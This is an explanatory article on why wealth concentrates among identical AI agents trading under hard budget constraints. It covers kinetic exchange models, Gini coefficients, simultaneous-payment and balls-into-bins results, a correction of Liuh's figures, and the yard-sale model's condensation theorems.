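# Wealth concentration among identical AI agents trading under hard budget constraints

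## The question and how concentration is measured

An AI agent here is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out tasks with little supervision. An agent economy is a set of such agents that pay one another, or outside parties, for goods, services or compute. Anyone who builds one faces a puzzle that economists and physicists know from far simpler models. When identical traders start with equal amounts of money and trade by rules that favour nobody, a few soon hold much of the money and many hold very little.

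Part of the explanation is that money can be divided unequally in many more ways than equally. Suppose four agents start with one unit of money each, and the units then pass between them at random. There are 35 ways to divide four whole units among four agents, and only one is equal. In twelve of them, one agent has three units, another has one, and two have nothing. Random trading will therefore usually leave the money unequally divided, even if no agent is cleverer than the rest and no trades are rigged. How unequal the agents become, and whether the same agents stay on top, depends on the trading rule and on what happens to an agent that runs out of money.

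### Agents with budgets

AI agents already hold real budgets. In August 2026 Mercury, a financial platform for businesses, launched payment cards for them. As PYMNTS reported in *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* (2026), a person creates the card, and the agent makes purchases without anyone approving each one. Each company sets the budget and chooses the allowed merchants and spending categories. The system declines anything outside those rules, and the agent cannot raise its own limit.

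Agents have begun to earn money too. On 22 November 2026, Visa's crypto unit announced an experimental wallet for users in the United States. According to CoinLab's *Visa launches AI agent wallet paying out in OUSD* (2026), agents that a user has verified with a Visa card can do work such as market research or video creation and be paid in a stablecoin, a dollar-pegged digital currency. The next day, the first marketplace listed just over 25 open tasks paying 10 to 50 coins each, so this labour market is very small.

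Agents don't trade mostly with one another in either case. Mercury's cards pay merchants, and Visa's agents collect from buyers who post tasks. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin, Leibo and colleagues (2025) would call these arrangements permeable, meaning not sealed off from the human economy. They expect a vast and highly permeable agent economy to emerge without anyone designing it, and count worse inequality among its dangers. Permeability also matters for the mathematics because many of the models assume a closed economy with a fixed stock of money.

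Under a hard budget constraint, an agent cannot spend more than it holds and has no credit. An agent whose balance is too low to make its next payment is broke, and stays broke until somebody pays it. In practice, the people behind an agent decide how hard the constraint is. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, plans wallets that let the account holder cap an agent's spending, at $10 for example. But according to Papper's *Announcing Cloudflare Wallets*, a user who exceeds the cap can ask an authorised person to raise it or add money.

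A budget can also fail to cover the compute that agents use. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each received $300 and a computer, with instructions to make as much money as possible. In 72 hours they earned nothing and ran up about $2,800 in charges for running the models. This exceeded the $2,100 they started with between them, so the $300 cannot have been a hard limit on everything each agent used.

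### Kinetic exchange models

The puzzle about identical traders comes from kinetic exchange models, in which randomly paired agents transfer money by a fixed rule while the total stays constant. At each step the model picks two agents, i and j, and a winner. If agent i wins, the two balances change as follows, where Δ is the amount at stake:

(wᵢ, wⱼ) → (wᵢ + Δ, wⱼ − Δ)

The models differ mainly in how they set Δ. In the one-coin game it is always one unit, while in the yard-sale model it is a fraction of the poorer agent's wealth. The word "kinetic" comes from the physics of gases. Sinha (2003), in *Stochastic Maps, Wealth Distribution in Random Asset Exchange Models*, compares the agents to particles whose random collisions circulate wealth, much as colliding gas particles exchange energy without changing the total.

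The sociologist John Angle published a model of this kind in 1986, and the economist Eleonora Bennati published another in Italian journals soon afterwards. Physicists arrived at the same idea independently around 2000 and learned only in 2005 that Angle had published it first. The most influential of their papers was by Adrian Drăgulescu and Victor Yakovenko. *Twenty-five years of random asset exchange modeling* (Greenberg and Gao, 2023) reviews this history and the literature that followed.

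In these models, a "fair" trade can mean that both agents have the same chance of winning or that each agent's expected gain is zero. Under a rule that researchers nickname "theft and fraud", the loser hands over a share of its own wealth, so even with equal chances of winning, the richer agent loses on average. Greenberg and Gao point out that if agents could refuse trades, trading in this economy would stop as soon as any difference in wealth appeared. The yard-sale model is more troubling because it meets the stricter standard of zero expected gain, so its inequality cannot come from trades that are bad bets for one side.

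Most of these models also impose a hard budget constraint by allowing a trade only if it leaves neither agent in debt. The "affine wealth" model instead lets agents go into debt down to a fixed limit, and its results fit survey data on American household wealth very closely.

Even a good fit is limited evidence about causes. The simplest exchange models have no goods or production, and their agents have no strategies. They prove that inequality can arise without differences in talent or effort, but not that it arose that way in a particular economy. Greenberg and Gao themselves argue that the field needs to represent economic structure more explicitly to explain more.

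### Putting a number on inequality

The usual measure is the Gini coefficient, named after the Italian statistician Corrado Gini. It runs from 0, when all agents hold the same amount, to nearly 1, when one agent holds everything. To compute it, take the gap between the balances of every pair of agents, average those gaps, and divide by twice the mean balance:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2N²μ)

Here N is the number of agents, xᵢ is the balance of agent i, and μ is the mean balance. The double sum counts each pair twice.

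In one of the common divisions from the counting example above, four agents hold 0, 0, 1 and 3 units, so the mean is 1. The two agents with nothing do not differ from each other. Each is 1 unit below the agent with one unit, which adds 2 to the total gap, and 3 units below the richest, which adds 6. The two agents with money differ by 2. The gaps add up to 10, or 20 when each pair counts twice, and the denominator is 2 × 16 × 1 = 32. The Gini coefficient is therefore 20/32, or 0.625.

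That is closer to the maximum than it looks, because the coefficient cannot exceed 1 − 1/N with N agents. This limit is 0.75 for four agents and 0.999 for a thousand, so comparing economies of very different sizes can mislead. Greenberg and Gao list national figures from around the year 2000. The coefficient for wealth ranged from 0.55 in China to 0.80 in the United States, and for income from 0.29 in Germany to 0.42 in China. The wealth figures are the better comparison because an agent's balance is a stock of money.

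A second measure is the top share, the fraction of all wealth held by the richest agent, or by the richest one or ten per cent. The top one per cent of American households held 29.9 per cent of household wealth in 1989 and 35.5 per cent in 2013. Researchers report top shares alongside the Gini coefficient because very different distributions can have the same coefficient. The table shows four ways to divide 24 units among four agents.

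| Balances | Gini coefficient | Share of the richest agent | Agents with nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 6, 6, 6 | 0 | 25% | 0 |
| 0, 0, 6, 18 | 0.625 | 75% | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1, 21 | 0.625 | 87.5% | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 24 | 0.75 | 100% | 3 |

The two middle rows have the same coefficient. If the next purchase costs one unit, half the agents in the 0, 0, 6, 18 economy can't afford it. In the 1, 1, 1, 21 economy every agent can, although the richest agent holds more.

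Both measures describe a single moment, so they miss turnover, the rate at which agents change places between poor and rich. For example, two economies might both have balances of 0, 0, 1 and 3 every week. In the frozen economy, each agent keeps the same balance. In the rotating economy, each agent holds each of the four balances in turn over four weeks. The Gini coefficient in any one week is 0.625 in both. If each agent's balance is averaged over the four weeks, the coefficient is still 0.625 in the frozen economy but 0 in the rotating one, because every agent there averages one unit.

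A simple way to measure turnover is to list the richest tenth of agents on one date and count how many have dropped out of that group by a later date. This requires records that track each agent over time, so balances from a single day are not enough.

### Stable inequality and condensation

In some exchange models, the proportion of agents at each wealth level eventually stops changing, even though individual agents keep moving between levels. The resulting distribution is called stationary, and it can be very unequal. Other models never reach a stationary distribution, and wealth keeps flowing upward until one agent, or a vanishing share of agents, has nearly all of it. Physicists call this condensation.

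A small change in the rules can determine whether wealth stays spread out or ends up with one agent. Greenberg and Gao compare two early models in which agents pass fixed amounts of money to one another. Bennati let agents with nothing stay in the game, where they could win but not lose, and the money settled into a stable spread. In 1998, Slava Ispolatov and colleagues removed agents who reached zero, and one agent eventually accumulated all the money. Wealth also always condenses in the basic yard-sale model, even though its bets are fair.

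Tracking the measures over time distinguishes stable inequality from condensation to one agent. Under stable inequality, the Gini coefficient levels off below its maximum of 1 − 1/N. If wealth is condensing to one agent, the coefficient climbs towards that maximum, the top share climbs towards 100 per cent, and the identity of the richest agent stops changing. Where agents can trade only with their neighbours in a network, money may instead collect with several locally rich agents, so the richest agent's share can stop well short of 100 per cent.

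A short experiment with a few dozen AI agents could show a steady Gini coefficient throughout and still be on the way to condensation. Jean-Philippe Bouchaud and Marc Mézard proposed a model in 2000 in which money flows between agents at fixed rates while each agent's wealth also grows or shrinks at random. A standard approximation yields a stable wealth distribution, but in the version where everyone trades with everyone, any finite group of agents eventually condenses.

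A stationary distribution does not guarantee much turnover, either. In one family of models, each agent holds back its own fixed share of its money from every trade. The overall distribution settles, but the agents that hold back nearly everything always become the richest. The agents in these models differ in how much they hold back, which raises the question of what would make AI agents identical.

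### What "identical" means for AI agents

AI agents with equal budgets can still differ in trading ability, unlike the interchangeable traders in the theoretical models. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents representing 69 employees each received $100 and haggled over the employees' belongings for a week. The company ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, and in the other two each participant had an even chance of getting a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer than a Haiku agent, in a market where the median price was $12. One broken folding bicycle sold for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was, with the same human buyer and seller both times.

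The people with the weaker model did not seem to notice their disadvantage, since they rated the fairness of their deals almost exactly as the others did. This is a good reason to measure balances instead of relying on impressions. The market was too short to test whether a small edge in price compounds into a large one.

Even in the all-Opus runs, the agents were not fully identical. Each had its own goods to sell and its own prompt, written from an interview with the person it represented. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices those participants had set. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel in which agents traded books, also found that the model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. The market fell short mostly because the agents knew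 too little about what their people wanted.

A strict test of the puzzle would therefore give every agent the same model, prompt, budget, information and position in the market. Position matters because in one network model that Greenberg and Gao review, an agent's wealth depends almost entirely on how many trading partners it has, so copies of a single agent would end up rich or poor depending on where the designer placed them. If all these conditions were equal, any differences in wealth would come from luck in whom an agent meets and randomness in the model's output. Experiments that equalise only some of these conditions can still be informative, but a wealth gap in their results may have causes other than exchange.

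### Wealth is not yet power

A large balance gives an agent power only if the agent can use the money to affect what others do. Often it cannot, because the money belongs to an owner, the person or organisation for whom the agent acts, and the owner may also control how it is spent. With the ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, agents can pay merchants, but a human must approve every purchase. An agent under that rule could hold the largest balance without being able to make any purchase on its own. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, expects this safeguard to disappear and argues that it should, because an agent that needs approval each time is merely "a faster checkout button".

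Turnover also affects power, because an agent that stays richest for years can become a supplier or customer that the others cannot do without, while one that is richest for a week has little time to make others depend on it. A ranking of agents can also hide who is in control. If the owner of the richest agent in the 0, 0, 6, 18 economy splits its 18 units evenly among three agents, the Gini coefficient among agents falls from 0.625 to 0.33, but that owner still has three quarters of the money.

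## Fixed prices and no credit

It is easiest to work out how rich an agent can get by luck alone in an economy where every payment is the same size and no agent can borrow. Agents that keep buying the same service at a posted price come close to this.

### The one-coin game

At each step of the one-coin game, a randomly chosen agent gives one unit of money to another randomly chosen agent. If the first agent has nothing, no money moves. The comparison between such payments and collisions of gas molecules is older than the game. According to *Colloquium* (2009), a review by Yakovenko and the economist J. Barkley Rosser, the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot made it in 1960. He realised that it implied an exponential distribution of money, with many small balances and ever fewer large ones, but dropped the idea because it did not produce the very large fortunes described by Pareto's law.

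Drăgulescu and Yakovenko (2000), in *Statistical mechanics of money*, simulated the process with agents that all started with the same balance. At first the balances spread evenly to both sides of the starting point. Then agents began to pile up at zero, because their balances could not go below it, while luckier agents kept drifting upwards. The distribution became lopsided and eventually stopped changing, although each agent's own balance continued to fluctuate strongly. The simulations produced the same final distribution when the stake was a random fraction of the pair's average balance or of the average across the whole economy, and even when the model included firms that borrowed money, hired workers and sold products.

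The final distribution is easy to derive for a large population. Let m be the mean balance, in units of one payment, and let pₖ be the share of agents that hold exactly k units. A round is the time in which each agent gets one turn to pay on average. Only agents with at least one unit can pay, and they make up a share 1 − p₀ of the population, so each agent receives an average of 1 − p₀ units per round.

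Cao, Motsch and Garcia Umbarita (2026), in *Wealth exchange under ceiling and flooring constraints*, write out an equation for the change at every level of wealth. There is a shortcut to the solution. Once the distribution has settled, as many agents must move up from k units to k + 1 as move down from k + 1 to k. Agents move up when somebody pays them, at a rate of (1 − p₀)pₖ, and move down when they pay, at a rate of pₖ₊₁. Setting the two equal gives

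pₖ₊₁ = (1 − p₀) pₖ

Each level therefore holds a fixed fraction of the agents at the level below, which is the definition of a geometric distribution. Its mean is (1 − p₀)/p₀. The mean has to equal m because trading neither creates nor destroys money, and this determines the share of broke agents:

p₀ = 1/(1 + m)

With a mean balance of one unit, half the agents have nothing, a quarter have one unit, an eighth have two, and so on.

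The Gini coefficient follows from the same formula. For balances in whole units, the average gap between pairs of agents can be rewritten using Tₖ, the share of agents that hold more than k units:

G = 1 − (T₀² + T₁² + T₂² + …)/m

In the one-coin game Tₖ is (m/(1 + m))ᵏ⁺¹, and the sum simplifies to

G = (1 + m)/(1 + 2m)

| Mean balance, in payments | Broke agents | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
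| 1 | 50% | 0.667 |
| 10 | 9% | 0.524 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.502 |

If agents hold $10 on average and pay $1 at a time, about one in eleven is broke at any moment. If the price drops to 10 cents, only one in a hundred is. But the Gini coefficient barely changes, because it doesn't depend on the scale of the balances. Once payments are small, giving the economy ten times as much money stretches the distribution without changing its shape. A designer can reduce the number of broke agents by raising budgets or cutting prices, but neither will bring the Gini coefficient much below one half.

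A seller that sets its own price can also undo the benefit of larger budgets. Drăgulescu and Yakovenko consider a monopolist outside the economy that sells to a small group of agents at a time. The share of agents able to pay a price P is about e^(−P/m), where m is the mean balance, so the seller's income is proportional to P × e^(−P/m). Income is highest when P equals m, and at that price only 37 per cent of agents can afford the product, however much money the economy contains.

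### Why chance favours an unequal division

The geometric distribution appears because the one-coin game spends equal time, in the long run, in every division of the money it can reach. This follows from every payment being as likely as its reversal. If agent A has just paid agent B, the chance that B pays A on the next step equals the chance that A would pay B on the previous one.

If three agents have three units between them, there are ten ways to divide the money. In one, each agent has one unit. In three, a single agent has everything, and in the other six the balances are 2, 1 and 0. In the one-coin game, each of the ten divisions occurs equally often, so the money is evenly divided only a tenth of the time.

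The reversal argument also holds under many other sets of rules. *What the Boltzmann money game teaches us about statistical mechanics* (2025) extends it to players who can trade only with others nearby and to transactions among several players at once. The only essential condition is that the game is fair, meaning that it favours neither side. *Nonequilibrium statistical mechanics of money/energy exchange models* (2023) studies versions in which payments tend to favour the richer or the poorer player, and connects their unfairness to the loss of reversal symmetry.

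The formulas above assume a large population, so an experiment with a small one, such as ten agents, should be compared with an exact calculation for that number of agents. Scalas, Garibaldi and Donadio analysed the game exactly in *Statistical equilibrium in simple exchange games I* and concluded that some of the physical analogies in earlier work needed revision.

### How much the richest agents hold

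A Gini coefficient of one half sounds high, but the top of this distribution is modest. When the mean balance is many times the price, the geometric distribution is nearly exponential, and the share of agents with more than x units is e^(−x/m). The richest fraction q of the agents then holds this share of the money:

q × (1 − ln q)

The top one per cent therefore hold 5.6 per cent of the money, the top ten per cent hold 33 per cent, and the bottom half hold about 15 per cent. In 2013 the richest one per cent of American households held a share more than six times as large as that of the top one per cent here.

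The richest of N agents has, on average, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N times the mean balance. For 1,000 agents this is about 7.5 times the mean, or 0.75 per cent of all the money. The sum grows only logarithmically, so the richest of a million agents would have about 14 times the mean, which is very far from condensation.

### When every agent pays at once

In the one-coin game, payments happen one at a time, whereas a software platform might collect from all its agents in the same billing cycle. Liuh (2025) studied an economy with simultaneous payments in *How Fixed-Amount Transactions and Liquidity Constraints Amplify Wealth Inequality*. All agents start with one unit. In every round, each agent that has money must pay one unit to a recipient drawn at random from the whole population, including itself. Agents with no money pay nothing but can still receive payments.

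Liuh's comparison of fixed payments with random exchange contains errors, and correcting them reverses its conclusion. Liuh concluded that fixed payments and a hard budget constraint together produce much more inequality than random exchange and create a "poverty trap". That would have been a warning for agent economies, which are likely to have both features. The corrected figures in this table come from solving Liuh's own equation again, not from a published correction.

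| | Liuh's benchmark | Benchmark, corrected | Liuh's figures when all pay at once | All pay at once, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broke agents | none | 50% | 55.1% in the abstract, 41.4% in the table | 41.4% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.649 | 0.58 |

The largest error is in the benchmark. Liuh uses the geometric distribution with a mean of one unit, the same distribution that the one-coin game produces. The paper gives its Gini coefficient as 1/(2m + 1), where m is the mean, or 1/3 in this case. The correct value is 2/3, so the printed value is one minus the Gini coefficient. The printed formula also implies that inequality vanishes as budgets grow, but the Gini coefficient actually levels off at one half. Liuh also says that the benchmark has no broke agents, but the paper's own formula, pₖ = (1/2)ᵏ⁺¹, puts half the agents at zero.

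This correction alone overturns the main claim. Even the highest Gini coefficient Liuh reports for the new rule, 0.649, is below the benchmark's true value of 0.667.

### Solving Liuh's equation

The figures for the new rule also need checking. Let a be the active share, the fraction of agents that can pay in a given round. In a large population, the number of payments an agent receives in a round follows a Poisson distribution with mean a. This is the standard distribution for counts of independent chance events, and its variance equals its mean.

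Write X for an agent's balance in the settled state. In each round the agent loses one unit if it has any, and then receives a random income. The average of X² must be the same before and after the round. After the payments go out, this average has changed by −2m + a. The incoming money adds 2a(m − a), because the average balance at that point is m − a, and it also adds a + a², the average square of the income. These changes must cancel:

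−2m + a + 2a(m − a) + a + a² = 0

Rearranged, this becomes

m = (2a − a²)/(2(1 − a))

With a mean balance of one unit, the active share is 2 − √2, or 58.6 per cent. The broke share is √2 − 1, or 41.4 per cent, so the figure in Liuh's table is correct, not the one in the abstract.

Cancrini and Posta had published the solution years earlier, in *Propagation of Chaos for a Balls into Bins Model* (2018). They studied a process in which one ball is taken from each non-empty bin and all of these balls are thrown back into bins at random. This is Liuh's economy if the bins are agents and the balls are money. Their result implies that the share of agents who are broke is √(1 + m²) − m for any mean balance m, which is again 41.4 per cent when m is 1.

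The 55.1 per cent in the abstract and the Gini coefficient of 0.649 are consistent with each other, because the equation gives both if the mean balance is about 0.63 units instead of one. The calculation probably lost more than a third of the money, although Liuh reports checking that the total stayed constant.

The calculation of the correct Gini coefficient starts from the broke share, p₀ = 0.414, and works up through the wealth levels. An agent ends a round with nothing only if it began with zero or one unit and received no payment. The chance of receiving no payment is e^(−a), or 0.557, so p₀ + p₁ is 0.414/0.557 and p₁ is 0.330. The equations for the higher levels then give the remaining shares in turn.

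| Units held | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of agents | 0.414 | 0.330 | 0.157 | 0.062 | 0.023 | 0.009 |

The shares of agents with more than 0, 1, 2 and 3 units are 0.586, 0.256, 0.099 and 0.037. The squares of these shares, plus the tiny squares for larger holdings, add up to 0.42. The Gini coefficient is one minus this sum, or 0.58.

Liuh also simulated 1,000 agents, and found that 45.2 per cent were broke and the Gini coefficient was 0.618. Neither number matches the solution, and the differences look too large to be due to chance with that many agents. But both numbers are below the true values for the one-coin benchmark, so the simulation also suggests less inequality than in that game.

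### Why simultaneous payment is more equal

Balances spread out less when everyone pays at once than in the one-coin game, because less is left to chance. In the one-coin game, chance decides both when an agent gets paid and when it has to pay. When everyone pays at once, each solvent agent pays exactly one unit per round, and only its income is random. Liuh's explanation is the fixed price and the budget constraint, but the one-coin game has both.

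Compared with the one-coin game, simultaneous payment reduces the share of broke agents most, in relative terms, when budgets are large. At a mean balance of ten payments, 5.0 per cent of agents are broke under simultaneous payment and 9.1 per cent in the one-coin game. At a mean of a hundred payments, the shares are 0.5 and 1.0 per cent. The Gini coefficients are much closer, at roughly 0.50 and 0.52 when the mean is ten and almost the same when it is a hundred.

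The effect is visible even with three agents and three units of money. Cancrini and Posta calculated how often each division occurs when all agents pay at once. The money is divided equally 19 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent in the one-coin game, and one agent holds everything 14 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent. Every division can eventually lead to every other in this process, as Cancrini and Posta note, and only the frequencies change. This contradicts Liuh's argument that the budget constraint puts many divisions out of reach.

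*Propagation of chaos for a General Balls into Bins dynamics* (Cancrini and Posta, 2021), a later paper, makes it possible to separate the effect of the price from that of the pattern of income. It keeps the rule that every solvent agent pays one unit per round but changes how the payments are distributed. In one version, each payment is more likely to go to an agent that has already received one in that round, so income comes in clumps and the balances settle into a geometric distribution. This is the same distribution as in the one-coin game with the same mean balance, and its Gini coefficient is 0.667 when the mean is one unit.

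At the other extreme, no agent can receive more than one payment per round. If there are no more units than agents, every agent ends up with either one unit or none. If there are exactly as many units as agents, each agent gets one, and the Gini coefficient is zero.

All these economies have the same fixed price and ban on credit, yet their Gini coefficients range from 0 to 0.667. The allocation of paid work therefore deserves as much attention as the price when designing an agent economy. A platform that spreads jobs evenly can keep balances much closer together than one that assigns each job independently at random.

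### Is there a poverty trap?

To explain the trap, Liuh correctly observes that agents with no money cannot pay, and that agents with money lose on average because they pay one unit per round and receive only 0.586. Liuh infers that agents drift down to zero and then struggle to leave.

The second half of this doesn't follow. A broke agent receives at least one payment in a given round with probability 1 − e^(−0.586), or about 0.44, so an average spell without money lasts about 2.3 rounds. The solvent spell that follows lasts about 3.2 rounds on average. Escapes are often brief, as Liuh says, but every agent goes through the same cycle. Over a long run, each agent is broke 41.4 per cent of the time, and the agents' average balances converge.

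The flow of money also runs in the opposite direction from what the word "trap" suggests. In a typical round:

- A broke agent pays nothing and receives 0.586 units on average, so it gains 0.586.
- A solvent agent pays one unit and receives 0.586 on average, so it loses 0.414.

In this economy, the hard budget constraint effectively subsidizes broke agents. They are excused from a payment that every other agent must make, but remain just as likely to be paid. Solvent agents bear the cost, since somebody would otherwise have received each missed payment. The same holds in the one-coin game. With a mean balance of ten payments, a broke agent gains 0.91 units per round on average and a solvent one loses 0.09.

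The constraint also stops inequality from growing indefinitely. If agents could borrow without limit, their balances would follow roughly independent random walks and keep spreading apart. Drăgulescu and Yakovenko describe the ban on negative balances as crucial to reaching a stationary distribution, and found that allowing limited debt increased inequality.

All of this depends on broke agents still getting paid. In the one-coin game and in Liuh's economy, an agent with nothing is as likely to receive the next payment as the richest agent. A market would take the subsidy away if it removed agents that ran out of money, or if agents had to spend money before they could earn any, for example on the compute needed to do a job. In an economy like that, a hard budget constraint could trap broke agents, but Liuh's model has no such trap.

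### A limit on the richest agent

Computer scientists have also studied the process in which everyone pays at once, which they call repeated balls-into-bins. They use it to model a network of computers that pass tasks to one another at random, where each computer can handle one task per round. They wanted to know how long the longest queue could get, which corresponds to the balance of the richest agent in an agent economy.

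*Self-Stabilizing Repeated Balls-into-Bins* (Becchetti, Clementi and colleagues, 2018) proves that with n balls in n bins, the fullest bin will almost certainly hold on the order of log n balls. The process reaches this state from any starting arrangement within a number of rounds proportional to n, then almost certainly stays there for any period bounded by a power of n. Even an agent that started with all the money would soon lose nearly all of it.

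The proof relies on the drift that Liuh describes as pushing agents into poverty, which also stops any agent from staying rich. With as many balls as bins, each bin that holds two or more balls must be offset by at least one empty bin. Becchetti and colleagues use this to show that, after the first round, at least a quarter of the bins are almost certainly empty. Each of the other bins sends out one ball per round, so a bin receives at most 0.75 balls per round on average. A non-empty bin also loses one ball per round, so a large pile shrinks by at least a quarter of a ball per round on average.

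Los and Sauerwald (2023) extended the result to larger budgets in *Tight Bounds for Repeated Balls-into-Bins*. If the mean balance is m units, the richest of n agents holds an amount of order m × log n, and the share of agents with no money is of order 1/m. Their simulations, with up to 10,000 bins and up to 50 balls per bin, agree with both results. The richest agent's share of the money is therefore of order (log n)/n, which shrinks towards zero as the population grows, whereas condensation would require it to stay large.

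### Slow turnover in rich economies

Larger budgets slow turnover, a drawback that the Gini coefficient does not measure. Under simultaneous payment, a solvent agent's average loss per round equals the share of agents that are broke, so the average number of rounds before an agent with k units runs out is k divided by that share. When the mean balance is one unit, an agent with ten units runs out after about 24 rounds. When the mean is 100, an agent with only the average balance takes about 20,000 rounds. Raising budgets a hundredfold makes going broke rare, but it also lets an early lead last for thousands of rounds.

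Inequality takes just as long to appear. Decision Science News' *Counterintuitive problem* describes a room of 100 people who start with $100 each. At each tick of a clock, everyone with money gives a dollar to a random other person. Nobody can run out before the 100th tick, and by then each person has given away $100 and holds only what others have given them. Those amounts typically differ from $100 by about $10, which makes the Gini coefficient about 0.06. It would take thousands more ticks to approach one half. An experiment that gave AI agents large budgets and stopped after a hundred purchases could therefore report near-equality in an economy heading for a Gini coefficient eight or nine times as high.

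## Stakes that grow with wealth, and agents removed when broke

When every payment is the same size and broke agents can still earn, chance makes wealth unequal, but one agent never ends up with all of it. One agent can end up with everything if the stakes depend on how much the traders own, or if agents leave the market when they run out of money.

### The yard-sale model

*Distributions of money in model markets of economy* (Chakraborti, 2002) introduced the best-known rule with variable stakes. Two agents meet at random, each puts in as much money as the poorer one has, and they split the pot at random. Brian Hayes named it the yard-sale model in a magazine article the same year. In a common later version, the two agents flip a fair coin for a fixed fraction of the poorer one's wealth.

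The coin flip represents a pricing mistake. If an agent pays $50 for something worth $45, $5 of wealth passes to the seller, even though both sides agreed to the deal. Moukarzel (2011) argues in *Multiplicative Asset Exchange with Arbitrary Return Distributions* that the stake should scale with the poorer agent's wealth, because a rich agent would not agree to a trade in which it could lose far more than it could win.

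Suppose an agent with $100 keeps trading with richer partners, and the stake is always 20 per cent of its own balance. If it wins, it has $120. If it then loses, it pays 20 per cent of $120 and has $96. Losing first and winning second also leaves $96, so one win and one loss cost the agent 4 per cent of its money. Logarithms turn this repeated multiplication into addition, and the typical change per trade is

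½ ln(1.2) + ½ ln(0.8) = ½ ln(0.96) ≈ −0.02

After 100 trades, the typical balance is about 13 per cent of what the agent started with.

| Wins in 100 trades | Final balance, starting from $100 |
|---|---|
| 45 | $1.71 |
| 50 | $13 |
| 55 | $99 |
| 60 | $749 |

Every bet is fair, so the average over all possible runs is still exactly $100. A few very lucky runs keep the average that high, and only about one run in seven ends above $100. The calculation assumes that the partners always stay richer, which is realistic for an agent that is losing money but not for a very lucky one.

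The same bets barely affect the richer partner. A stake of $20 is only 2 per cent of a $1,000 balance, and the typical loss depends on the square of that percentage, so it is about 0.02 per cent per trade, compared with 2 per cent for the poorer agent. If the agents bet 2 per cent of the poorer one's wealth instead of 20 per cent, the poorer agent takes about 10,000 trades to fall as far as it would have in 100.

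Chakraborti simulated 1,000 agents with an average of one unit of money each. After 10,000 trades, or about 20 per agent, many agents were already poor and a few were rich. After 15 million trades, more than 99 per cent of the agents had nothing.

Moukarzel shows that agents also keep roughly the same rank once condensation is under way, and that the typical balance shrinks faster the lower an agent ranks. With 20 per cent stakes, the poorest agent typically loses about 2 per cent per trade and a middle-ranked agent about 1 per cent.

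### Why fair bets end with one winner

Börgers and Greengard (2023), in *A new probabilistic analysis of the yard-sale model*, give a proof of condensation that needs little more than school algebra. Write each agent's balance as a share of all the money, and add up the squares of these shares. The sum is 1/N if N agents have equal shares, and 1 if a single agent has everything. When agents with shares x and y make a fair bet of size s, their contribution to the sum becomes either (x + s)² + (y − s)² or (x − s)² + (y + s)². The average of the two is

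x² + y² + 2s²

Each fair bet therefore raises the sum by 2s² on average. Because the sum cannot exceed 1, the squares of all future stakes can add up to at most ½ on average, so the stakes must shrink towards zero. A yard-sale stake is a fraction of the poorer agent's wealth, so it can stay close to zero for every possible pair only if at most one agent has substantial wealth.

By the same argument, at most 5,000 bets on average will have a stake of at least 1 per cent of all the money, however long trading goes on.

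With fair odds, each agent's chance of ending up with everything equals its starting share, because its expected share never changes and its final share is either zero or one. Identical agents with equal budgets therefore have equal chances, and even an agent that starts with half the money has a 50 per cent chance of losing it all. Börgers and Greengard point out that betting a smaller fraction of its wealth than others do doesn't change an agent's chance of ending up with everything.

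The Gini coefficient rises for a similar reason. It is based on the average wealth gap between pairs of agents, and a fair bet can widen the expected gap between two agents but never narrow it. Suppose an agent with $100 makes a fair bet of $20. If a bystander also has $100, the gap between them grows from zero to $20 whether the agent wins or loses. If the bystander has $150, the gap of $50 becomes either $30 or $70, so its average stays at $50.

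In *An H theorem for Boltzmann's equation for the Yard-Sale Model*, Boghosian, Johnson and Marcq (2014) proved that in a very large population the coefficient only rises and approaches 1. The title refers to Ludwig Boltzmann's H theorem, a similar one-way law for gases. In a small group, the coefficient can fall after a trade that the poorer agent wins, but its expected value never falls.

Cardoso, Gonçalves and Iglesias (2020), in *Wealth concentration in systems with unbiased binary exchanges*, extended the result far beyond the yard-sale model. They proved that wealth condenses, and that trade dries up, under any exchange rule that meets these conditions:

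- Agents trade in pairs, and the outcome depends only on how much money the two have.
- Trading neither creates nor destroys money, and nobody can go into debt.
- Both agents have an expected gain of zero in every possible pairing.
- Zero is the only balance at which an agent gets permanently stuck.
- The population is infinitely large.

The theorem does not apply to the one-coin game because a broke agent can only gain, which violates the condition of zero expected gain. Under the theorem's conditions, an agent with no wealth cannot lose anything, so it must also have no chance of winning and can never recover.

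In the one-coin game, payments between solvent agents raise the sum of squared balances by two on average. When a broke agent receives a unit from an agent with y units, the sum changes by 2 − 2y, so it falls if y is more than one. Once the distribution has settled, these falls cancel the rises on average.

The later paper *Equal opportunities lead to maximum wealth inequality* (Cardoso, Goncalves and Iglesias, 2022) drops the requirements that agents trade in pairs and that total wealth stays fixed. Wealth still condenses if every agent has the same expected percentage growth and all of them face some risk. Money from outside an agent economy therefore won't prevent condensation if it arrives in proportion to what each agent already has. The theorem doesn't cover equal payments to every agent, because they increase small balances by a larger percentage.

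None of these theorems shows how quickly wealth concentrates. In *Bounding the Approach to Oligarchy in a Variant of the Yard-Sale Model*, Cohen and Boghosian (2023) knew of no explicit limit on how fast the Gini coefficient rises in models of this kind. They derived one for a modified model in which stakes grow more slowly once both agents have more than the average balance.

### How much help the poorer agent needs

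Condensation stops if the odds favour the poorer agent enough to offset its typical loss. If the stake is a fraction f of its wealth, Moukarzel's formula for the winning probability it needs is

p = ln(1/(1 − f)) / ln((1 + f)/(1 − f))

The money ends up with one agent unless the poorer agent wins more than 50.5 per cent of trades with a 2 per cent stake, 55 per cent with a 20 per cent stake, or 63 per cent with a 50 per cent stake. With 20 per cent stakes, this happens even if the poorer agent wins 54 per cent of the time and so has the advantage in every trade. If the poorer agent wins 60 per cent of the time, the balances settle into an exponential distribution with a Gini coefficient of one half, as in the one-coin game with large budgets.

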